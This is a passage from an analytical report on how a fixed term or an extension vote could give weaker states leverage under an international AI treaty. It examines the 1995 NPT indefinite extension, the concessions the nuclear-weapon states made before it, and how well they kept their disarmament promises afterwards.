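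States also revise agreements when no vote is scheduled. Haftel and Thompson argue that governments renegotiate as they learn what a treaty entails, and that they are most likely to learn this when a foreign investor brings a dispute under it. They found strong support for this argument in an original dataset of renegotiated bilateral investment treaties, under which two countries promise to protect each other's investors.

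The weaker parties to an AI treaty might learn in a similar way from a refused inspection or a failed claim for access, and a fixed term would then give them a date to use what they had learned. But renegotiation shows only that the parties changed the treaty, and they might have done so to strengthen a promise, weaken it or clarify its wording. A study of leverage would have to record which side asked for the change and whether the other would otherwise have refused.

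### Withdrawal clauses and notice periods

Withdrawal clauses vary mainly in how soon a state may leave and how much warning it must give. Koremenos and Nau analysed 86 agreements in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Finke uses their analysis in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) to judge a proposed four-month notice period for an AI treaty. Four months falls at the 28th percentile, so most of the agreements require longer notice. The NPT requires only three months, which is surprising for a treaty whose members might leave to build nuclear weapons.

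A longer notice period has mixed effects on a threat to leave, because it gives the other parties time to offer concessions but also gives the departing government time to change its mind or lose office. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice, so the US exit that Trump announced in June 2017 took effect only in November 2020, and it lasted 107 days. In AI, the advantage that the weaker state was threatening to take away might disappear before a year's notice ended.

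Koremenos argues in *The Continent of International Law* that details such as notice periods keep states from using exit clauses in ways that disrupt cooperation. If she is right, drafters have generally tried to make exits orderly, and an orderly exit worries the other members less. A weaker state that wanted leverage would therefore have to ask for a clause that let it leave quickly if a leading state broke its promise.

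Finke also reviewed a group of well-known arms control and environmental agreements, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke chose these treaties deliberately, so the review cannot show how common such criteria are elsewhere. But weaker parties that wanted an AI treaty to expire unless the leading states met stated targets would find no model in these agreements.

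### Why the data cannot measure leverage

None of these studies measures whether weaker parties got stronger ones to fulfil their obligations, and the main sample could not easily be used to do so. Koremenos counts an extended agreement as a new one only if the parties renegotiate it, so the NPT remains a single observation despite its 1995 extension. The coders also worked from the text of each agreement, so they could record that Article X.2 required a decision after twenty-five years, but not what governments demanded in return for their votes.

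A successful threat leaves little trace in data of this kind. If a leading state keeps its promise because it fears losing the vote, the weaker parties renew the treaty. If it breaks its promise and the weaker parties are too dependent to object, they also renew it. A dataset would record both treaties as having continued. Counting withdrawals has a similar flaw, since a state that gets what it wants by threatening to withdraw has no reason to do so.

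Even a direct comparison of how well states comply with fixed-term and permanent treaties could mislead. If powerful states kept more of their promises under fixed-term treaties, it might be because they feared a vote, or because they had accepted fixed terms only for promises they already meant to keep. The opposite result would be just as ambiguous. If fixed-term treaties tend to demand more, as Koremenos suggests of the coffee agreements, states could break more promises under them and still change their conduct more than under permanent ones.

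A better study would examine treaties under which a powerful state owed weaker members something specific, such as money, access or a reduction in weapons. It would record how much the state delivered in the years before and after each scheduled vote, and compare this with similar duties under treaties that had no vote. If delivery rose as a vote approached and fell once the treaty became permanent, that would be fairly good evidence of leverage. Researchers would also need to know what each side expected to lose if the treaty lapsed, because a vote that nobody expected to fail would be a poor test.

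Random sampling would find few suitable treaties. If three in 142 agreements are deeply unequal, a sample would need about 2,400 agreements to include fifty deeply unequal ones, and only some of those would have fixed terms or extension votes. Researchers would do better to look for such treaties deliberately and reconstruct the bargaining from archives and interviews, but they would have to avoid choosing only cases in which a threat had worked.

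## Documents and testimony from the 1995 NPT extension

The papers and recollections of diplomats who worked on the 1995 conference record some of what the treaty datasets leave out, including what governments asked for in return for extending the NPT and what the nuclear-weapon states thought they would have to concede. They also show that most of the states that insisted in the 1960s on a decision after twenty-five years did not try to use it as leverage.

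### Why the treaty had a decision point

The United States and the Soviet Union, the treaty's main drafters, had sought unlimited duration since their separate drafts of 1965. Thomas Graham's *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989) traces the argument that followed, using a history by Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian delegate at the talks. Graham was then general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and he later led the American campaign for indefinite extension. His chronology is useful, but his reading of the law suited his government.

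Italy first tried to tie a right to leave the treaty to its review conferences. The National Security Archive (1967) holds a July 1967 paper containing an Italian amendment under which states that raised no objection after a review conference would confirm their adherence. A state that did object would presumably have been free to leave.

In October Italy proposed a fixed term with automatic renewal instead. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967) contains its reasons. The Italian delegate, Caracciolo, observed that few treaties had outlasted a generation and thought a promise to last forever would make this one less credible. He accepted that a very short term would also have drawbacks, and left the number of years as X for others to fill in. Italy also wanted specific disarmament commitments, because the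 nuclear powers were asking everyone else to renounce the weapons unconditionally.

Switzerland made the leverage argument explicitly in a note that Graham quotes, telling the negotiators that the non-nuclear states could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear-weapon states failed to make progress on disarmament.

Other governments wanted to keep open the possibility of having nuclear weapons themselves. According to Nielsen and Simpson, the drafters had Italy and West Germany particularly in mind when they wrote the extension and withdrawal clauses. Both countries worried that NATO might dissolve and wanted to preserve the option of a European institution with its own nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* records that Australia's prime minister objected to giving up the nuclear option even for twenty-five years.

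The American and Soviet co-chairmen presented their compromise, the present Article X.2, on 18 January 1968. The wish to build other disarmament measures on the treaty explains why the term was long, but not why it was twenty-five years rather than the twenty Spain had suggested.

The clause did not specify what would happen if the parties failed to reach a decision, which left room for dispute. Egypt accepted the clause only on the understanding that it could not bring the treaty to an end after twenty-five years. Graham concluded that if the parties boycotted the conference or reached no agreement, the treaty would continue indefinitely until a majority decided otherwise. The legal scholar George Fischer thought the text ambiguous but read it as allowing a majority to end the treaty after twenty-five years. Graham took this to mean only that a majority could set a later end date. An opponent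 could have replied that a treaty which "shall be extended" by a decision is not extended without one. Nobody settled the question before 1995, and it affected how much the nuclear-weapon states had to fear from a deadlock.

By 1995, Italy and Switzerland both supported indefinite extension. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland (2025), in *A subtle call to greatness*, quote Italy's statement to the conference that the main danger was no longer the arms race but the spread of weapons to new states and perhaps terrorists. The industrial countries that demanded a deadline in 1967 could plausibly have built a bomb if the treaty lapsed, whereas the states that wanted to use the deadline in 1995 were mostly poorer and had fewer alternatives to the treaty. The same could happen under an AI treaty if the countries closest to building advanced systems demanded a sunset clause at the start and had lost interest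 in it by the first vote.

### Five ways to extend the treaty

By 1995 diplomats had turned the choice of durations in Article X.2 into several distinct proposals. Jean du Preez, who handled the NPT at South Africa's foreign ministry, describes a chart of five options in an article for the Arms Control Association. His colleague Peter Goosen drew up the chart for a meeting with Deputy President Thabo Mbeki on 1–2 April 1995.

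| Option | What would happen next | Who would need a majority later |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The treaty continues with no further decision | Nobody |
| Single fixed period | The treaty ends on a set date | Nobody |
| Automatic rollover | A new period begins unless a conference decides otherwise | States that want to stop |
| Rollover by positive vote | A new period begins only if a conference approves it | States that want to continue |
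| Rollover on conditions | Each review conference sets and checks conditions, such as progress on disarmament | Depends on how the conditions work |

Automatic rollover is the green light rule, and rollover by positive vote is the red light rule. Conditional rollover would have tied the treaty's survival most directly to disarmament, but it faced a serious legal objection. Graham had argued that the conference could decide only how long to extend the treaty, and that any new condition would require an amendment, which each nuclear-weapon state could veto.

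At a preparatory meeting in September 1994, the Non-Aligned Movement produced two proposals to extend the treaty by a rollover of twenty-five years, one with a vote and the other without. The chairman asked South Africa for a legal analysis of the options, and Goosen presented it in January 1995. The analysis identified what became known as the "third option", an endless series of fixed periods under the red light rule. Observers, including the Acronym Institute, took this for South Africa's own proposal, but du Preez says his government had not yet considered it.

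He did recommend it to the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, in a memorandum of 27 February, suggesting periods of fifteen years. In the memorandum he also opposed any option that might let the treaty lapse for good, and advised against revealing South Africa's position too early, so that the country could mediate between the two camps. Nzo never formally approved the memorandum. Some delegates also misunderstood the proposal because Goosen had said the series would extend the treaty "in perpetuity", which they took to mean indefinitely.

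With fifteen-year periods, the parties would have voted again in 2010 and 2025, and under the twenty-five-year plan they would have next voted in 2020. Craig and colleagues report that Venezuela instead proposed a five-year extension and Nigeria a single fixed term.

### Concessions before the conference

The preparatory meeting of September 1994 alarmed Western governments. Barely half the treaty's parties attended, according to *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020), the record of a 2018 meeting in Rotterdam where scholars questioned diplomats from the 1995 conference. Low attendance threatened extension because the treaty required a majority of all parties, not just of those present. Only 84 of the 140 parties had attended the 1990 review conference. With the same turnout and membership, an extension would have needed 71 of the 84 votes.

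The nuclear-weapon states then made a series of concessions, most in the four weeks before the conference opened on 17 April 1995. The dates from 23 March onwards come from the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995).

| Date in 1995 | Concession | Evidence that the deadline caused it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | The United States drops its proposal for an easy exit from the nuclear test ban after ten years | Fairly good |
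| 23 March | The Conference on Disarmament agrees a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | Weak |
| 4 April | Britain announces that it will withdraw its WE-177 free-fall bombs by the end of 1998 | Timing only |
| 6 April | Britain and France stop asking for the test ban to exempt safety tests | Moderate |
| 6 April | Britain, France, Russia and the United States reaffirm their commitment to Article VI | Strong, but it added no new duty |
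| 11 April | The Security Council adopts Resolution 984, on the five powers' security assurances | Strong |

The best evidence concerns American thinking. Onderco and Nuti report that officials in Washington concluded in November 1994, after an internal debate, that indefinite extension would not pass without concessions. About two months later, the United States gave up the ten-year exit from the test ban. On 13 February President Clinton wrote to Nelson Mandela asking for South Africa's support, and linked extension to completing the test ban, starting talks on fissile material and further cutting the American and Russian arsenals.

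The movement on testing may have another explanation. Craig and colleagues argue that by the mid-1990s the major nuclear powers had tested enough to sustain their weapons programmes for the foreseeable future, so a ban would mainly restrain other countries. A government that believed this might have dropped the easy exit even without the deadline, since other states could have used it too. The deadline probably affected when the United States moved, and perhaps whether it moved at all. The British and French change of position fits the same pattern, but both governments were also bargaining in the Geneva test-ban talks and could have changed position for reasons that arose there.

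The case that the extension vote helped produce Resolution 984 is stronger. The participants in Rotterdam said the five nuclear powers would not accept new obligations as part of the review process but would accept them beforehand to build support for extension. Resolution 984 updated the Security Council's 1968 promise of help for non-nuclear members threatened or attacked with nuclear weapons. Many non-nuclear states also wanted a legally binding promise that the five would never use such weapons against them. The United States was prepared to consider one if it had to, but China would not change its position, and the Americans never needed to make the offer. The non-nuclear states may therefore have settled for less than the United States was willing to give.

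The fissile material mandate is a poor example of a concession because it came out of multilateral talks and senior American officials already thought it worthwhile. Onderco and Nuti add that the subject hardly came up in the discussions about extension. Only the date connects the British bombs with the conference, and Britain may have delayed an announcement it would have made anyway.

Most of what the nuclear-weapon states could complete before the decision was statements and negotiating positions. The test ban and the withdrawal of the British bombs would both come after it, when the other parties would no longer have a vote to withhold.

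### From Pretoria to New York

At the Pretoria meeting in April, Nzo favoured a limited extension, while his adviser Abdul Minty favoured a single fixed period. Du Preez recalls that Mbeki surprised the officials by rejecting both. Mbeki thought the treaty too important to risk, and he regarded freedom from nuclear annihilation as something close to a human right. South Africa would support indefinite extension without conditions but also propose a set of principles with moral weight. Goosen and du Preez drafted the principles overnight.

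Nzo announced the policy in New York on 19 April. He told the conference that ending the treaty, whether through conditions or a fixed term, was unacceptable. He suggested that each review conference use the principles as a "yardstick" for progress on disarmament. He also opposed a vote, because a narrow majority would weaken the treaty.

South Africa had now agreed to the nuclear-weapon states' main demand, indefinite extension, before negotiating what they would promise in return. It gained great influence over the text but could no longer threaten to withhold its support. Its decision also made it harder for other states to refuse. When the non-aligned foreign ministers met at Bandung in Indonesia on 25–27 April, several criticised South Africa, but they could not agree on a common position against indefinite extension.

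The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, asked the South Africans to turn their proposal into a draft. He personally favoured a rolling extension of twenty-five years, according to Onderco and Nuti, but most wanted a decision by consensus. He took the draft to a private group of about twenty-five delegations, so most of the treaty's members had no say in the wording. The group worked through eleven versions of the principles and agreed a final one on 3 May.

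Indonesia asked the United States to give the preparatory meetings in the review process a role closer to that of the review conferences, and the Americans did not object. Russia disliked the idea because it feared the meetings would become a place to negotiate new obligations, but it too accepted the change as a worthwhile concession.

Canada had meanwhile been collecting signatures for a resolution on indefinite extension, and presented it on 5 May. Du Preez reports 103 signatures, while Onderco and Nuti report 104. The list later grew to 111.

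There were also two rival texts. Mexico's made extension conditional on disarmament measures, according to Sven Jurschewsky, a Canadian delegate who said that some of its ideas had come from his own delegation. The other, from Indonesia and a group of like-minded states, fourteen in all by the Acronym Institute's count, called for extension by successive periods of twenty-five years. Neither text came to a vote. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, did not press his proposal hard, and the participants in Rotterdam thought that his government had probably intervened.

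Voting would have been complicated anyway, because the parties had never agreed on a procedure. They had provisionally settled on a single ballot listing all the proposals, but not on whether to eliminate the least popular one after the first round or the second. According to the Acronym Institute, many governments were thought to prefer a twenty-five-year rolling extension as their second choice, so it might have been eliminated early despite being the option that most members could accept. The drafters of an AI treaty with more than two options for renewal would need to fix the order of elimination in advance.

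Egypt had concluded that it couldn't stop the extension, but until the end it threatened to demand a vote, which nearly everyone else wanted to avoid. It insisted that the conference vote on both the extension and a resolution on the Middle East, or on neither. The United States appealed directly to President Mubarak, but the Egyptian delegation did not give way. The United States did get Israel's name removed from the resolution. Egypt then refused to sponsor it, so the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored it themselves.

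On 11 May the conference adopted the package without a vote. Dhanapala avoided the word "consensus", which some opponents would have rejected. The decision on extension instead recorded that a majority favoured it, so a government could let the decision pass without saying that it agreed.

### What the package promised

The package consisted of three decisions and the Middle East resolution. Daryl Kimball and Randy Rydell summarise them in an article for the Arms Control Association.

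The first decision strengthened the review process. Conferences would continue every five years, each after three sessions of a preparatory committee, and states could set up subsidiary bodies at them on particular issues. States would use the conferences to consider future steps as well as review the past, and to assess progress on the principles in the second decision.

The second decision, *Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, included a disarmament programme with three main parts:

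- complete the negotiations on a comprehensive test ban no later than 1996;
- negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons;
- pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals, with their elimination as the ultimate goal.

The document also called for further steps to assure non-nuclear members against nuclear attack. Only the test ban had a deadline. It also made demands of the weaker parties and their suppliers, including that new exports of nuclear material should go only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

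The third decision made the treaty permanent. The Middle East resolution endorsed a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in the region. Its main target was Israel, which had not joined the NPT and so was not bound by anything the conference decided.

The Acronym Institute calls the three decisions a "politically binding package". The governments that adopted them had made a public commitment, but the disarmament programme was not a legal obligation and the conference set no penalty for breaking it. The extension did not depend on the programme either. Onderco and Nuti's participants recalled that the drafters first listed the three decisions on one line, then moved them to separate lines so that the extension would not look conditional on the other two. Kimball and Rydell put more weight on the preamble to the extension decision, which emphasises the other decisions.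 That wording supports a claim that the nuclear-weapon states owed something in return, but it gives no one a right to reverse the extension if those states do not keep their commitments.

The conference also failed to agree a final declaration on how well the parties had carried out the treaty since 1990. The nuclear-weapon states wanted approval for their progress, while the non-aligned states wanted a programme of future disarmament. The parties therefore made the treaty permanent without agreeing whether the nuclear-weapon states had complied with Article VI.

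### Could the weaker parties have refused?

The treaty had 178 parties, so indefinite extension needed 90 votes. Canada had more than enough signatories, but not by a wide margin. If 14 of the original 103 had changed their minds, or 22 of the eventual 111, 89 would have remained, one too few.

Du Preez thinks this could have happened. Canada did not publish its list, and many non-aligned delegates told the South Africans privately that they had signed without instructions from their capitals. He believes many of them would have opposed indefinite extension in a public vote. He cites a survey of delegations' statements at the conference by two advocacy groups, the Campaign for the NPT and the Nuclear Age Foundation. The groups counted between 63 and 73 states in favour of unconditional, indefinite extension and about 92 that preferred an alternative or were undecided.

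The Acronym Institute's count supports the opposite conclusion. Of the 116 statements in the general debate of 18–25 April, it found that 78 supported indefinite extension, though only 35 did so unconditionally. Ten made other proposals and 18 expressed no preference, which leaves ten unclassified. If all 78 supporters had voted as they spoke, the nuclear-weapon states would have needed only 12 more votes from the remaining 100 parties.

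The two counts differ partly because they measure different things. A state that wanted indefinite extension together with disarmament commitments was a supporter in the Acronym Institute's wider total, but might not appear among the unconditional supporters in the survey. Such states were probably decisive. The Rotterdam participants thought that the signatories would not have honoured the Canadian resolution without some concessions. This suggests that the weaker parties did have leverage, and that they used it to get the principles and the stronger review process.

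Opponents could also have denied the nuclear-weapon states a majority much more easily than they could have won one for an alternative. If all 92 states in the survey had held out, they could have narrowly blocked indefinite extension. To impose a rolling extension, they would have needed 90 votes for a single text, and some of them were merely undecided. If they had succeeded in blocking indefinite extension, the conference would therefore most likely have ended without a decision.

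Under the American reading of Article X.2, a deadlock would have changed little, because the treaty would have continued until a majority agreed to stop it. Craig and colleagues conclude that the opponents would have gained nothing from a deadlock and would have angered the United States, which perhaps goes too far. The nuclear-weapon states wanted the largest possible majority, and a treaty that continued only on a disputed interpretation would have been worth less to them than one its members had endorsed. A deadlock would have hurt them by creating uncertainty and weakening the treaty's legitimacy, but this was a much weaker threat than a certain end to the treaty. An AI treaty would avoid the problem if it stated exactly what happens when its members fail to decide.

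Craig and colleagues regard the result as a near-total victory for the United States and attribute it to American dominance after the Cold War. The US delegation had 58 members, against 25 in 1985. The conference met in New York instead of Geneva at Washington's suggestion, and more small states had permanent missions in New York. American officials persuaded several Pacific microstates to join the treaty in time to take part, and the Department of Energy paid to fly in a representative of Palau.

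The campaign also tried to split the Non-Aligned Movement by dealing with its members separately. Just before the conference, Secretary of State Warren Christopher pointed out that an American-led aid package had saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, resigned in the final week when his government dropped its opposition, and blamed outside pressure. According to Onderco and Nuti, the White House had asked Venezuela to remove him. One would expect a leading state to break up a coalition this way, though the evidence is stronger for Mexico and Venezuela than for the many smaller states the campaign approached.

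Michal Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* (2022) gives a less one-sided explanation. As Craig and colleagues summarise it, the United States succeeded because a wide network of allies and partners helped it lobby, offer inducements and divide the opposition. Craig and colleagues accept that this fits the record but argue that the network was a product of American power. The difference matters for AI because a leading state with poor diplomatic relations might lose such a vote if the network was decisive, but might not need many friends if power alone was enough. The 1995 case can't settle which explanation is right, because the United States had both power and a network.

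South Africa's decision is the most disputed. Craig and colleagues cite research arguing that its need for American investment and aid ruled out any position that would endanger relations with Washington. Du Preez says he talked with South African and US officials, both then and later, and found no sign of American pressure on Mbeki. General Colin Powell and President Clinton had written to Mandela in February, but Du Preez says the letters only prompted the meeting in Pretoria. Both versions may be partly true, since a government that depends on another's goodwill can take that dependence into account without being threatened.

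The evidence suggests that the weaker parties could have refused a consensus and might have denied the nuclear-weapon states a majority. They probably could not have ended the treaty or forced the nuclear-weapon states to accept a rolling extension. The more interesting missed opportunity may have been to hold out longer for firmer promises. The United States had been prepared to offer more on security assurances, but China would also have had to give way.

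### How far to trust the participants

The accounts of this episode come from people who took part in it. Du Preez wrote some of the memoranda he describes, and his article is in part a tribute to Goosen. He worked from the documents and his own notes, so he is a good source on what the February memorandum recommended, but a weaker one on why Mbeki decided as he did. His view of how other delegations would have voted is an informed guess.

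For Onderco and Nuti's project, the organisers interviewed twenty-eight veterans separately, collected archival papers and then let scholars question a smaller group together. This exposed disagreements that a single memoir would have hidden. Jurschewsky traced the principles to a conversation with Goosen at a pool table in an English country house, followed by a joint draft just before the conference. Minty replied that the diplomats had no authority for such talks, and that the idea came from an internal South African debate that he had led.

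But the discussion took place twenty-three years after the event, and archives had released only some of the papers the organisers requested. The editors twice removed passages from the transcript at a participant's request. The former officials in the room came from the United States, Russia, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Egypt and South Africa, and a German academic who had advised his government also took part. Nobody represented Mexico, Indonesia, Nigeria or Venezuela, the states behind the rival proposals.

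Testimony like this can establish that American officials expected to make concessions, because several of them had no reason to invent it and it fits the events of early 1995. But no vote took place, and the testimony cannot show how one would have gone. The instructions that non-aligned governments sent to their delegations in New York would be better evidence of that, but if du Preez is right, many of the states on the Canadian list had not yet sent any.

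## The record of the nuclear-weapon states after 1995

On 15 May 1995, four days after the conference made the NPT permanent, China exploded a nuclear device at its Lop Nur test site. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would resume testing after a three-year pause. In the Principles and Objectives, the conference had asked the nuclear-weapon states for "utmost restraint" in testing until a test ban took effect. China tested again on 17 August 1995, 8 June 1996 and 29 July 1996, and France carried out six tests between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996.

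Governments that had just given up their vote had reason to feel cheated, but the timing alone does not show that losing the vote led China and France to test. China had also tested in June and October 1994, with the vote still ahead. Chirac had won the presidency on 7 May 1995, and the testing pause he ended was the policy of his predecessor, François Mitterrand. France would probably have resumed testing under Chirac whatever the conference decided, although an approaching vote might have made him wait.

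### What happened to each promise

The nuclear-weapon states met the only commitment in the 1995 package that had a deadline, which was to finish negotiating the test ban. They have a worse record on the commitments without deadlines.

| Promise in 1995 | Deadline | Outcome | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the test-ban negotiations | 1996 | Met in September 1996 | Treaty not in force; the United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification |
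| Show "utmost restraint" in testing until then | None | Ten Chinese and French tests, the last in July 1996 | Moratoriums hold, under strain |
| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | None ("early conclusion") | A few weeks of talks in 1998 | No treaty |
| Make "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals | None | Large American and Russian cuts, mostly before 2010 | No treaty limits any of the five arsenals |
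| Take further steps to assure non-nuclear members against attack | None | No global, legally binding assurance | Unresolved |
| Support a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | None | A conference planned for 2012 never met | UN talks since 2019, without Israel or the United States |

The proposed test ban became stricter after the other parties had given up their vote on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1995 France and then the United States accepted a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. India blocked consensus on the finished text in Geneva a year later, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and all five nuclear-weapon states signed it that day.

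But the 1995 promise covered only the negotiation of the test-ban treaty. The treaty cannot take effect until forty-four named states have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48; approval required a two-thirds majority. Russia ratified it in 2000, but President Putin withdrew the ratification in November 2023. The European Leadership Network's *Stop the bleeding* (2024) describes this as the first step backward on bringing the treaty into force since 1996. Russia says it will not test unless the United States does.

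The same paper counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Russian and 45 Chinese, so a ban disadvantages the United States and Russia much less than it does China. This supports the argument that the major powers gave up testing partly because they no longer needed it. The drafters of an AI treaty could learn from this record to set a deadline for bringing a promised agreement into force as well as for negotiating it.

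Negotiations on the fissile material treaty hardly got started. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed the negotiating mandate in March 1995 and set up a committee in August 1998, but the committee met for only a few weeks. The Conference works by consensus, and Pakistan later prevented talks from resuming. Pakistan has never joined the NPT, so NPT members could not have changed its position by threatening to end the NPT. China has also resisted an interim halt to the production of fissile material. It was ready to block the 2022 review conference over such a halt, according to Project Ploughshares' *Death by a Thousand Red Lines*.

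Arms reductions are harder to judge. According to figures the US government later declassified, its stockpile halved from about 22,000 warheads in 1989 to 11,000 in 1995, the year of the extension decision. It fell only to 10,500 by 2000, then halved again to 5,100 by 2009. In 1995, many delegations wanted the nuclear-weapon states to go beyond the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START II), but that treaty never took effect. Its eventual successor, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each from 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

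New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain* (2026) reports that modernisation has replaced reduction as the normal policy of nuclear-armed states, and that China is among those expanding their arsenals. Britain had planned to hold no more than 180 warheads but raised its ceiling to 260 in 2021. The world's nine nuclear-armed states together still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) count cited in The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*.

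The Middle East zone depended on Israel, another state outside the NPT. In 2010 the parties agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but it never took place. The sponsors of the 1995 resolution, the United States, Russia and Britain, could have pressed harder, though none could have delivered the zone alone. Egypt has always treated the zone as important. When the 2015 review conference collapsed over it, Egypt's representative said that the 1995 resolution had underpinned the treaty's indefinite extension, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting.

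### How a review conference exerts pressure

A review conference cannot impose penalties, so it relies on embarrassment. Members first agree on commitments specific enough to check. The nuclear-weapon states then report on what they have done, other governments question them in public, and members agree on a final document that records a shared verdict and sets the next commitments. The 64-point action plan of 2010 is still the main yardstick, as the European Leadership Network notes, because no later conference has agreed on a replacement.

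The review process is vulnerable because every stage needs the cooperation of the states under review. At the 2022 conference, the nuclear-weapon states seemed ready to report twice in each five-year cycle, on standard forms, and to discuss the reports in dedicated sessions. Russia then rejected the final document, so the plan was not adopted. A working group tried again in 2023, but China, Iran and Russia prevented agreement on even modest changes.

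At the last preparatory meeting before the 2026 conference, Ireland spoke for 49 states that wanted more transparency and accountability. Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball (2025), in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, write that the delegates came close to agreeing on reforms until disputes emerged on the final day. China was the main opponent. Potter and Bidgood (2025), in *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, write that China insisted that countries under an ally's nuclear protection should also have to report on those arrangements.

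Potter and Bidgood point out that the rules of procedure adopted in 1975 allow votes on matters of substance, and that consensus is only a tradition. The parties could therefore adopt a document criticizing the nuclear-weapon states even if those states objected. But the nuclear-weapon states would reply that they had never accepted it, and it would be of little use for judging their conduct at the next conference.

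At the 1985 review conference, the non-aligned states could have called a vote on their draft resolutions for a moratorium on nuclear tests and a freeze on nuclear arms. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* explains that everyone knew a vote would make a consensus declaration impossible. The non-aligned states instead let the conference print the drafts alongside the declaration, and the declaration passed.

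Consensus gives every member a veto, including a member accused of breaking the treaty. Most vetoes never become public, because delegations remove what they dislike while the text is still in draft. In 2022 only Russia openly opposed the final document, but France had already had references to no-first-use removed, and Britain had made sure the text did not commit it to an unconditional promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. Project Ploughshares observes that these states were better than Russia at keeping out what they could not accept.

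The conference president can pressure obstructing states by formally proposing a draft for adoption. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, calls this one of the president's most formidable levers, because a state that still objects has to do so publicly. In 2022 this exposed Russia as the objector, but the document still failed. Publicity works best on governments that care what other members think of them, and Russia was then six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

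Robert Einhorn, a former US State Department official, has proposed a way to make a veto less useful. As Potter and Bidgood summarise it, a final document could record disagreements ("some believe" one thing, "others believe" another) and list separately the recommendations that lacked consensus. A dissenting state could then no longer block the whole document. This would preserve the evidence against a leading state, but that state could still refuse new commitments.

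### Two agreements and three failures, 2000–2022

The 2000 conference agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, the most ambitious programme the parties have adopted. The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The steps also included finishing the fissile material treaty within five years and preserving the 1972 treaty that limited American and Russian missile defences. Much of the credit belongs to the New Agenda Coalition, a small group of non-nuclear states that negotiated directly with the five nuclear-weapon states.

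The 2000 review conference is the best evidence that such a meeting can get new promises from nuclear-weapon states without an extension vote. It came seven months after the US Senate had rejected the test ban treaty, which perhaps made the United States more anxious to show good faith. But getting promises was again easier than getting states to keep them. The United States left the missile defence treaty in June 2002, and the five-year target for the fissile material treaty passed without any negotiations.

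The 2005 conference ended with no substantive document. Delegates spent much of the month arguing over the agenda, including how far it should refer to the commitments of 2000. Joseph Gerson, a disarmament campaigner with the American Friends Service Committee, mainly blamed the United States for this failure and the next one, in remarks that Common Dreams (2015) published. His view is partisan, but the United States was reluctant to reaffirm the thirteen steps of 2000.

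The parties agreed again in 2010, when they adopted the action plan. The United States and Russia had signed New START weeks before, and President Obama had publicly committed to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. Because the largest nuclear powers already wanted to show progress, it is hard to credit the conference with changing their policy.

The dispute in 2015 was over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* explains that the draft final document would have had the UN Secretary-General convene a conference on the zone by 1 March 2016, apparently even if the states of the region could not agree on its agenda. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft. Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony*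 (2015) reports that they blamed Egypt and other Arab states for insisting on the date.

The parties were just as divided over disarmament. SIPRI records that some nuclear-weapon states and nearly thirty non-nuclear states that relied on nuclear deterrence rejected all proposals to speed it up. Many of the states that the 1995 bargain was supposed to compensate therefore opposed enforcing it. The parties to an AI treaty could divide in the same way if some weaker states depended on a leading state's systems for their defence or economy.

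Russia blocked the 2022 text because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupied. Mexico, speaking for more than sixty countries, had already complained that the draft fell far short on disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference*. If Russia had accepted the text, the conference would have adopted a consensus document that most of those countries considered inadequate.

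Review conferences may matter too little for their results to be worth counting. New Paradigms Forum's *The 2015 NPT Review Conference and the Nonproliferation Regime*, written by a former participant, argues that neither success nor failure corresponds to anything important outside the conference room. Potter and Bidgood don't go that far, but they call the adoption of a consensus document a dubious measure of success because states have so often ignored what they agreed to.

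### May 2026

The next conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, two months after the United States and Israel had begun a war against Iran. It ended on 22 May without a final document, the first time that three conferences in a row had failed. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his last draft forward for adoption. He said afterwards that no state had blocked consensus, because he had seen that there was none.

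The immediate obstacle was a paragraph in the draft stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the United States insisted on keeping the reference to Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the conference president, Viet, had dropped earlier language condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. If Viet had put the draft forward, either the United States or Iran would have had to reject it in public.

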